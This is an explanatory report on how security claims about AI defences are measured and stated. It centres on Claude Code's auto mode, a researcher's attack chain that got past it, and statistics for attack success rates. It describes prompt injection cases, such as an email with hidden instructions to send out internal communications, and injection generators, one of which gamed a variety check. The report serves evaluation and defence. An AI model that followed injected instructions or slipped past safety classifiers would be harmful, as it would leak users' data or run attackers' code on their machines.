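# Reporting standards for security claims about AI defences

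## What a security claim about an AI defence says

Companies that build or sell AI systems publish figures on how well those systems resist attacks. The usual figure is an attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. A security claim is a public statement that a defence resists attacks to some stated degree, such as a laboratory's report of a 2% attack success rate for its product. A defence is anything a developer or user adds to an AI system to stop attacks, such as extra training, a filter or a rule about what the system may open. People rely on these claims when they let an AI system read their email or run commands on their computers.

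### Attacks and defences

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks, and a low success rate for one is not evidence about the other. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. A user might attempt one by asking for malware as a scene in a play. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against the user's interest. Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on testing and safeguards published with the model. A user asks an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) to summarise an email, and the email contains hidden instructions to send out all recent internal communications. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by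 the US standards institute NIST, also treats direct prompting and indirect prompt injection under separate headings.

Some defences work on the model itself. A developer can train it to ignore orders inside documents, or tell it to do so in a standing prompt. Filters scan incoming content for anything that looks like an attack. Permission checks ask a person or a second model to approve an action before the agent takes it. Design restrictions remove an ability from the agent. For example, the programmer Simon Willison explains that Claude's web-fetching tool opens only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned, which should prevent an injected order from sending data to an attacker's address. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that a researcher still found a way around this restriction. The security company Sophos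 notes that no mainstream agent software has yet adopted the more thorough redesigns.

The arithmetic of the attack success rate is simple:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks tried

If an attacker sends 200 malicious emails to an assistant and four of them make it leak information, the attack success rate is 2%. That rate depends on who is attacking, so a claim needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. One threat model might describe a stranger who wants passwords, can edit a single public web page and doesn't know which assistant will visit it. Another might describe a specialist with a copy of the product and a month to practise on it. For the same assistant, the attack success rate could be 2% for the stranger and 50% for the specialist.

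### Who makes the claims

Laboratories publish security claims in system cards and product announcements, and vendors publish them on product pages. Some vendor claims can't be tested. For example, Gray Swan, which sells protection for AI agents and also tests models for laboratories, offers customers "ironclad protection". A vendor can also gain from a high attack success rate. The security firm PromptArmor advertises its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as having the leading attack success rates on models from every major provider.

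Researchers also make security claims, often to check someone else's. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a paper from April 2026, tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Anthropic had reported that, in production traffic, auto mode missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped. On the paper's 128 scenarios, the miss rate was 81.0%, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

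### The Auto Mode case

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It reads files and web pages, writes programs and runs commands on the user's machine. In manual mode, it prompts the user to approve actions, and users approve 97% of these prompts. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with automatic checks. Probes scan what the agent reads for injected instructions, and a classifier model allows or blocks each action before it runs.

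On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that new sessions on most paid plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Its evidence included a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which calls itself a "stealth AI security startup" in a job notice, *AI Red Teamer*. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each on every model, making 720 attempts per model. Anthropic reported that, with auto mode on, every attempt failed against all three of the Claude models in the test (Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). The attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against OpenAI's rival agent Codex, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic review switched on.

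Anthropic ended its announcement with the caution that auto mode "relies on classification systems and therefore does not eliminate risk". Its staff made shorter and bolder claims. Boris Cherny shared a chart with the figure 0.00%, and his colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The lethal trifecta is the dangerous combination of private data, hostile content and a way to send data out. The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) quoted Shihipar's remark in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* and asked for more independent confirmation.

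The security researcher Johann Rehberger then looked for an attack that would get past the defence. He reported on 26 August, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (published as wunderwuzzi, 2026), that a request to summarise a web page could lead, through steps that each looked harmless, to an attacker's code running on the user's computer. He tried three variants five times each, and they succeeded three, three and four times, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", as quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

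Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed and closed his report as "Informative". Its fuller reply is public only in his paraphrase, which describes auto mode as a convenience backed by a "best-effort classifier" and "not a security guarantee". He also says that Anthropic regards isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access as the real security boundary. Anthropic did not answer The Register, the news site that first covered the finding, and The Next Web found no public response either.

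The Trajectory Labs result is easy to confuse with another from the same summer, which also found no successful attacks against the same defence but came from a different tester, using different scenarios and a different product. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports an internal test of 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. It ran the test in Claude Cowork, using attacks by professional red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it). Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking, and 11 of the 129 scenarios had at least one successful attempt. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on this result.

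### How the parts of a claim move the number

Auto mode collected at least five other figures between April and August 2026, all of them for what got past it.

| Source | What the test contained | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, test by Trajectory Labs | 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten runs each | 0% |
| Anthropic, pilot with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after Anthropic hardened the classifier |
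| Anthropic, study with paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| BestHub, on *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81.0% |
| wunderwuzzi | One attack chain in three variants, five runs each | 60–80% |

Auto mode changed somewhat over those months, and the 81.0% figure is for an early version. But most of the spread must come from differences between the tests, because the three figures in Anthropic's own post range from 0% to 11% for much the same product. In that post, Anthropic warned against treating the 7% figure as the miss rate on real traffic.

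A security claim starts with the system tested and its version. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code v2.1.205 through a browser connection it had built itself, so the test did not cover the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review the week before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this could change the results. Safeguards can change a lot while a label like "with safeguards" stays the same. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The setting matters as much. VentureBeat took two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from a single system card: no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a coding environment, and a 17.8% success rate on the first attempt when the model worked through a graphical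 interface.

The Trajectory Labs test used attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against the newer models it tested, whereas Rehberger built his attack chain for Opus 5 in auto mode. Attackers who can study their target generally do better than a fixed set of attacks.

An attack success rate depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios, and the Opus 5 system card reports both. Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5, switching on the probes lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of scenarios broken at least once from 8 to 11.

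A scoring rule defines what counts as a successful attack. In the Trajectory Labs test, an attack had to lead to something that would be irreversible and harmful outside the test, such as data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing. Rehberger counted a run as a success once his code executed, which he demonstrated by having it open the Calculator app. It is unclear whether his attack counts as prompt injection. In an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison agreed with a reader that it is not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never follows a malicious instruction from the website. A scorer who counted only obeyed instructions would therefore give Rehberger zero out of fifteen, even though the attacker's code ran on the machine.

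The zero is a much smaller improvement over the Claude models' own baseline than over Codex's 5.83%. Trajectory Labs also ran the Claude models with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, and the average attack success rate was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 runs. The models already resisted nearly all of these attacks, which left very few for auto mode to stop. The result is therefore decent evidence that Claude Code resisted this set of attacks, but weak evidence about what auto mode added. The 129-scenario browser test is more informative on that point, since 3.70% of attempts succeeded without the safeguards.

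The last part of a security claim is who did the testing. Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test and published the result in a product announcement, where it called the test both "commissioned" and "independent". Rehberger looked for an attack chain that worked and wrote up the one he found. Neither set of attacks is a random sample of the attacks users will face.

### Why both figures can be true

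According to Crosley, the 72 scenarios did not include Rehberger's chain. That alone removes the contradiction, since every attack in a test can fail while an attack outside it works most of the time.

Including the chain would not have changed the headline much, either. Suppose Trajectory Labs had added it as a 73rd scenario and it had succeeded in seven runs out of ten, close to Rehberger's overall ten out of fifteen. The attack success rate would have been 7 ÷ 730, or 0.96%. A chart showing "under 1%" would still look excellent, and the product would still have a hole that opens two times in three for anyone who knows where it is. An average over many attacks describes an attacker who picks from the list at random, whereas a real one, having found something that works, uses it again. (Both figures also carry sampling error, and five runs per variant leave a lot of it.)

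So "no attack in this test succeeded" and "this attack usually succeeds" can both be true. Rehberger's result does contradict the broader reading that auto mode has solved the problem. Shihipar's remark encouraged that reading, and Anthropic disowned it in its reply to Rehberger. Crosley takes a similar view, that the reply was honest and that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product.

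Anthropic disclosed a fair amount about the test, including the versions, the number of runs, the definition of success and the model that served as practice target. Someone deciding how far to trust auto mode would still want answers to these questions:

- What was in the 72 scenarios, and how many different techniques did they cover? Seventy-two wordings of one trick would be a much narrower test.
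- Was auto mode switched on while the attacks were being tuned, or did they only ever practise on the bare model?
- In how many of the 720 runs did the model reach the hostile content? For the 129 browser scenarios Anthropic chose environments where it always would. The announcement gives no such assurance for the 72.
- Who or what judged success, and would that judge have counted code that ran but did no visible damage?
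- How many of the users' legitimate tasks did Claude Code finish in the same runs?
- Did Anthropic commission other tests that it has not published, and is Trajectory Labs free to publish this one in full?
- Does the result hold for the current version? Claude Code v2.1.257, released on 1 September, already narrowed what auto mode approves by itself.
- On Rehberger's side, how many designs did he discard before he found one that worked, and would the success rate survive a few hundred runs?

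## Case counts, repeated attempts and confidence intervals

A percentage can't be interpreted without its counts. Zero successes in five attempts and zero in 720 are both 0%. But an attack that works one time in five has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, and practically no chance of failing 720 times in a row. Readers can use the counts to calculate a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result. The method for calculating a 95% interval gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests.

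### Intervals for one rate

The textbook interval (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) fails for the low rates that security claims usually report. With zero successes the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point, as if five clean attempts had proved perfect safety. The Wilson interval avoids this. For x successes in n trials, with p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

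[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Statisticians also use the exact binomial interval. Its upper end is the true rate at which x or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the true rate at which x or more would. It is wider than the Wilson interval because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate.

Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode worked in three of five runs. The Wilson interval for that success rate is 23% to 88%, and the exact interval is 15% to 95%. The configuration that worked in four of five runs has a Wilson interval of 38% to 96%, so the data give no reason to think it is the better attack. Pooling all fifteen runs narrows the interval to 42% to 85%, but combines what Crosley describes as a primary chain with two configurations of a second variant. The runs are enough to show that the attack can work, but too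 few to show whether it works half the time or nearly always.

For a result of zero there is a shortcut. If the true rate is p, then n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the 3/n bound the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For zero in 720, the bound is 0.42%. A more careful version of Anthropic's 0.00% would be "under 0.42%, with 95% confidence, if the 720 runs were independent". This bound is one-sided; a two-sided exact interval allows 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n, or 0.51%.

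### Ten runs of the same scenario

That condition matters because the 720 runs were 72 scenarios repeated ten times. If a model always reacts to a given scenario in the same way, the nine repeats add no information, so only 72 trials count and the bound rises to about 4%.

The truth usually lies in between, and survey statisticians have a standard correction for it. Let m be the number of runs per scenario and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (they always agree). The design effect is

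design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth. For the Trajectory Labs test m is 10:

| ρ | Design effect | Independent trials that 720 runs are worth | Upper bound after zero successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.35 | 4.15 | 173 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 72 | 4.2% |

ρ can't be estimated from a test with no successes, because every run had the same result, but a similar test can provide an estimate. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11, the attack worked more than 40% of the time on average. ρ is about 0.35 if the successes were spread evenly over the 11 scenarios, and higher otherwise. If results in the Trajectory Labs scenarios were correlated to a similar degree, the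 bound on auto mode's failure rate would be nearer 2% than 0.4%. This is a rough guide at best, because the attacks and the product differed.

When an attacker gets many attempts at each scenario, even a small correlation between those attempts can greatly widen the confidence interval. Anthropic gave an attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the model works through a graphical interface. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. If the attempts were independent, the Wilson interval would be 0.3% to 0.9%. The correlation within scenarios (ρ) is only about 0.07, but with 200 attempts per scenario the design effect is about 15. The 2,800 attempts are therefore equivalent to fewer than 200 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.1% to 3%. With the safeguards on, the success rate fell to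 0.25%, again with all successes in one scenario, so a claim that the safeguards halved the risk would rest on very few scenarios.

### Performance on the test and performance beyond it

One result can support both 0.4% and 4% because they are bounds on different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes the two formally. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that might have been in the test, of which the actual questions are a sample.

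The benchmark question is how often these 72 attack scenarios would succeed if Trajectory Labs ran them repeatedly. Every run counts as an observation, and the bound of 0.42% holds even if some scenarios are more dangerous than others, provided that repeat runs of a scenario are independent. The generalized question is how often attacks of this kind would succeed, including ones Trajectory Labs could have written but didn't. Here the number of scenarios matters most, and the bound can be as high as 4%. Users care about the generalized question because the attacks they face won't be exactly those 72 scenarios.

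Comparisons between products run into the same problem. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The comparison of Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex may be such a case. Attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 runs against Codex, so they could have broken anywhere from five scenarios (four can supply only 40 successes) to 42. If they broke five, and none broke Claude Code, the evidence would be only suggestive, because all five would fall on the same side by luck one time in sixteen even if both agents were equally vulnerable to attacks of this kind. If they broke 42, luck would not be a plausible explanation. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of scenarios in which Codex failed at least once.

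Keller and colleagues recommend a technique that uses repeated runs more efficiently, the generalized linear mixed model. A simple version for attacks would be

log(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ

where pᵢ is the success rate in scenario i, μ is the overall level, and uᵢ is the amount by which that scenario is easier or harder than usual. The analyst assumes that the uᵢ follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. This splits the variation in results into a part between scenarios and a part within them. Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 language models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning, and it often gave narrower intervals than plain averaging. One example in NIST's summary concerns two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On problems about simple tables, the models answered any one question consistently but did much better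 on some questions than on others. On problems about logical fallacies, the questions were more alike, and the models wavered more on each.

The extra precision depends on the bell curve being about right, which it may not be for attack data. In the computer-use test, 13 scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts and one had 15, which looks more like two kinds of scenario than a smooth spread. If there are no successes overall, there is nothing to fit the model to, and an evaluator has to go back to the rule of three.

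### Duplicated attacks

Scenarios can also be correlated with one another. If 72 scenarios use only twelve techniques, and each technique always works or always fails, the scenarios provide only as much evidence as twelve trials. Zero successes in twelve trials gives an upper bound of 22% on the attack success rate.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found signs of heavy repetition in software-generated attacks. It studied two generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which train a model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for each one that works. Both attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used each collection to train a copy of the model to resist attacks, and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attack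 methods. The most effective method succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% of the time against the other.

That comparison is fragile. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that it amounts to 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40 that the team picked because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. The Wilson intervals, 33–63% and 16–43%, overlap. In the three other set-ups that the researchers tried, the larger collection gave the weaker defence twice, by only one task and two tasks out of 40, and the stronger defence once, by one task.

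For more direct evidence of repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe the trick behind each successful injection, then condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained attacks from a separate family. The score should keep rising if a generator keeps finding useful new tricks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after the first two of nine stages. Their own generator, which earned extra reward for unfamiliar strategies, reached about 0.60. The score is graded by a language model and measures coverage of one family of attacks, not the number of duplicates, but thousands of injections that add almost no coverage are probably rewordings of a few tricks. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy a check for variety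 by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

A vendor that advertises a test against thousands of attacks should also report how many distinct techniques they used and explain how it told them apart. Anthropic reports that one of its external tests included 1,130 attacks after duplicates were removed, but does not explain what it counted as a duplicate. If that step compared only wording, it would miss the kind of repetition that He and colleagues describe.

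### Attacks from outside the set

A confidence interval applies only to the population the tester sampled. Testers cannot sample randomly from future attacks because no list of them exists. If Trajectory Labs had run each scenario a thousand times without a successful attack, the rule of three would have put the success rate for those scenarios under 0.005%, but Rehberger's chain would still have worked as often as it did.

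The intervals also leave out scoring mistakes and later changes to the product. They measure only random sampling error, so a claim with a narrow interval can still be badly wrong. A wide interval, however, is enough to show that the test was too small to support the claim, even if the tester did everything else well.

### How many trials a claim needs

To claim an attack success rate under 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 independent trials without a success, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. If one attack succeeds, the tester needs 473 trials. A claim of under 0.1% requires 2,995 trials without a success. If each scenario is run ten times and the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.35, the 1% claim requires about 1,240 runs without a success, across about 124 scenarios. The Trajectory Labs result supports a rate "under 1%" for attacks of this kind in general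 only if ρ was below about 0.16.

Comparisons take far more. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and to 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference four times out of five. For 2% against 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 trials per group. A vendor who says that an update halved the attack success rate from 2% to 1%, on the strength of 500 trials before and 500 after, has probably not run a test that could show it.

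Laboratories don't always apply this reasoning to their own tables. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic highlights the best and second-best scores in each column of its prompt injection results. The captions warn that the highlighting ignores the margin of error, but the tables give no confidence intervals. In the coding test, Anthropic calls Opus 5 "somewhat less robust" than Sonnet 5, based on attack success rates of 0.56% and 0.31%. With 8,000 attempts per model, that gap would be statistically significant if every attempt were independent. But attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios for Opus 5 and 7 of 40 for Sonnet 5, and if the models were equally robust, two separate samples of 40 would still differ by at least that much more than one time in ten. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would be a more sensitive test, but readers can't do that from the totals.

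The same card has an example of good reporting. In the computer-use test, switching on the safeguards seemed to raise the attack success rate against Opus 5 with thinking turned off from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic explains that this was one extra success in 2,800 attempts and is "not distinguishable from noise".

### Success within k attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

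1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n estimates the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts. At p = 2%, fifteen attempts give a 26% chance. The formula conveniently turns a published single-attempt rate into something closer to a real risk, but it is often wrong.

Several laboratory figures can be used to check the formula's predictions. The external test with the 1,130 attacks is what Anthropic calls the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan built it with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several model developers, and patterned it on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. It has 28 scenarios, and the organisers kept attacks that had worked on several models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's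 *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The computer-use figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat. The last column of the table gives the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate. For the last three rows, that rate is the average over all attempts, and success is the share of scenarios broken at least once.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts (k) | Reported success within k | Formula |
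|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Indirect Prompt Injection | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% | 66% |
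| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 8.5% | 31% |

Because of the clustering described above, applying the formula to the average success rate always overstates the risk when rates differ between scenarios. For example, if one of ten scenarios breaks half the time and the other nine never break, the average rate is 5%, and the formula gives a 40% chance of success within ten attempts. In fact, the attacker almost always breaks the one weak scenario within ten attempts and never breaks the others, so the actual success rate across scenarios is about 10%.

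If an attacker learns from earlier attempts, the formula instead underestimates the risk. Suppose a first attempt works 1% of the time, and the model's response shows the attacker how to raise that to 10% for each later attempt. Using the 1% rate, the formula gives a 10% chance of success within ten attempts, but the real chance is 62%. A rate measured on single attempts from a fixed list doesn't capture this learning, so a claim about persistent attackers needs a test in which attackers can keep trying after seeing the model's responses.

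The choice of k also affects how products compare. On the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, a single attempt was about 15 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the ratio was 10. A single attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Smaller gaps on this test are less reliable. Anthropic calls Opus 5 the most robust model evaluated, at 2.0% within 15 attempts against 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, but with 28 scenarios, a change in one could account for the difference. The lowest figure outside the Claude family was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. The comparison across companies is also uneven, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the same benchmark.

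Safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the percentages do come from 14 scenarios, the decimal places are misleading, because the 95% Wilson intervals would be 52–92% without safeguards and 33–79% with them.

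No single k is right for every reader. Anthropic argues that 200 attempts is deliberately generous, because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and risk being detected with each attempt. This argument is reasonable for someone attacking one company's assistant from outside, but less so for someone who can buy the same product and practise on it privately. Publishing the rate at several values of k, as in the Gray Swan test, lets readers choose the one that fits their situation.

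### When one success is enough

Security specialists have a more basic objection to these averages. If a single stolen password can ruin a company, the average attack success rate seems like the wrong measure, even if it is only 0.5% with a narrow confidence interval.

The complaint is right about an attacker who has a particular target and time to search. For that attacker, the useful figures are the number of scenarios broken at least once and the success rate of the best attack in the test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a related request about AI agents in general. It points out that an agent that always fails on the same few tasks can have the same average as one that fails unpredictably on different tasks, but only predictable failures allow a targeted fix. It asks evaluators to run each task several times (the researchers use five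 runs themselves) and to publish the variation per task and the worst outcomes along with the mean.

Reporting counts matters even more for worst-case figures than for averages. Ten runs of a scenario without a successful attack still leave an upper bound of 26% on the success rate for that scenario. Zero successes in 720 attempts therefore puts a low upper bound on the average success rate across the 72 attacks, but a much higher one on the rate for any single attack, which might work one time in four and have failed ten times by chance. The number of broken scenarios also tends to grow with the number of scenarios and attempts, so a laboratory that tests more will look worse on this measure.

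For some attackers, the average success rate is the right measure. Anthropic notes that a single malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. The attacker who plants the text doesn't care which agents it compromises. If 100,000 agents read the page and the attack works on 0.4% of them, it succeeds 400 times, and at 4% it succeeds 4,000 times. Both rates are compatible with zero successes in 72 scenarios.

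## What counts as a successful attack and who decides

To calculate an attack success rate, evaluators need a definition of success and a judge, meaning the person, program or model that applies the definition to each run. Changing the definition or the judge can move the rate by tens of percentage points.

### Four definitions of success

Suppose a user tries ten times to make an AI office assistant write a phishing email and send it to the finance department. The assistant refuses four times. It agrees three times but produces only vague remarks about email marketing. In the other three attempts, it writes a convincing phishing email. It doesn't send the email in the first of these, it sends it to a mistyped address in the second, and the email reaches finance in the third.

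| An attack succeeds if the assistant... | Runs that count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't refuse | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| gives a usable harmful answer | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| takes a step towards the harmful action (here, tries to send the email) | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| completes the harmful action | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The right definition of a successful attack depends on the harm. If a user wants instructions for a weapon, a usable answer is itself the harm. If an attacker wants money from a bank account, the transfer matters more than anything the agent writes.

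Some tests record partial steps and completed actions separately. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) attacked eight web agents with pop-ups and other methods. For attacks placed in web pages, they recorded whether the agent clicked on the attacker's button or link and whether it completed the malicious task. Only completed tasks counted towards the attack success rate, which averaged 20.36% when the attacker could learn from earlier runs. A program checked whether the malicious change was still in place on the website at the end, so an agent that changed a setting and then changed it back would count as having resisted. That is reasonable for a setting but would not be for a leaked password, because a leak can't be undone.

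A narrow definition of success can also credit a defence for attacks that failed because the agent performed poorly. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests with a strict check that counts an attack as failed if the agent sends the money to the wrong account. With the default prompt, no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but in the logs the agent often put off financial actions whose details were unclear. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, and also counted incomplete attempts in a separate analysis. *Heads of Security* (2026) counts runs that exceed a length limit as failures for both the user and the attacker. A defence that pushed more runs past the limit would look safer, though the agent would also complete fewer legitimate tasks.

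A report of zero successful attacks is more convincing when success is defined broadly. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it diverts the agent from the user's task, even when the attacker's goal is not met. The defence stopped every attack on one benchmark under this definition, so none can have achieved the attacker's goal either. In the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code, an attack succeeded only if it caused irreversible harm, so the result of zero successes doesn't show whether the agent sometimes began to follow the attacker's instructions.

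Testers can also lower the measured attack success rate by choosing harder goals for the attacker. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), attacks against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.57% of cases where they only had to change the agent's answer, but in 7.90% of those where they had to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%.

### Humans, rules and models as judges

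Rule-based checks cost little to run and are repeatable. A program can reliably check whether money left a test account, but it is much worse at assessing text. The usual rule for jailbreaks searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help with that", so it detects only whether the model refused.

Human raters understand more than automated checks do, but they don't always agree and may lack the expertise to judge a response. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Raters also need a definition of harmful output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, because the model had tried to comply.

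Most large jailbreak tests use a model as the judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels. In one set of 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, humans counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. The published scores imply that the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench caught 55 of the 73 and wrongly flagged 30 of the 257 failures as successes. It would have reported 85 successes, which is fairly close to 73 only because the two kinds of error partly cancelled. If none of the attacks had worked, it would still have reported a success rate of about 12%. The best of the six, JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, wrongly flagged 3.9% of failures.

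In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human raters checked 6,642 answers that one model judge had flagged as harmful and agreed about only 1,437 of them (22%). Four other model judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these answers. The sample is harder than usual because every answer in it had already triggered one judge, so the result doesn't show that model judges are useless in general. But the errors matter because an attack success rate counts flagged answers. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags. That attack samples up to 10,000 answers per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed on the wrong verdict.

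### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let p be the true attack success rate. A judge's sensitivity (Se) is the share of real successes that it catches, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of failures that it correctly marks as failures. Then

observed rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose that 1% of attacks succeed, and that the judge catches 70% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. In 10,000 attacks, the judge would catch 70 of the 100 real successes and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 failures. The observed success rate would be about 2.7%, and nearly three quarters of the 268 reported successes would be false.

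Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Here that is 0.0068 ÷ 0.68, which gives the true 1%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 1978 and describes it as a correction for errors in medical tests.

With these error rates, the same judge overstates attack success rates below 6.25% and understates those above it. If a defence cut the true rate from 50% to 1%, the judge would report a fall from 36% to 2.7%, so a fifty-fold improvement would look like a thirteen-fold one.

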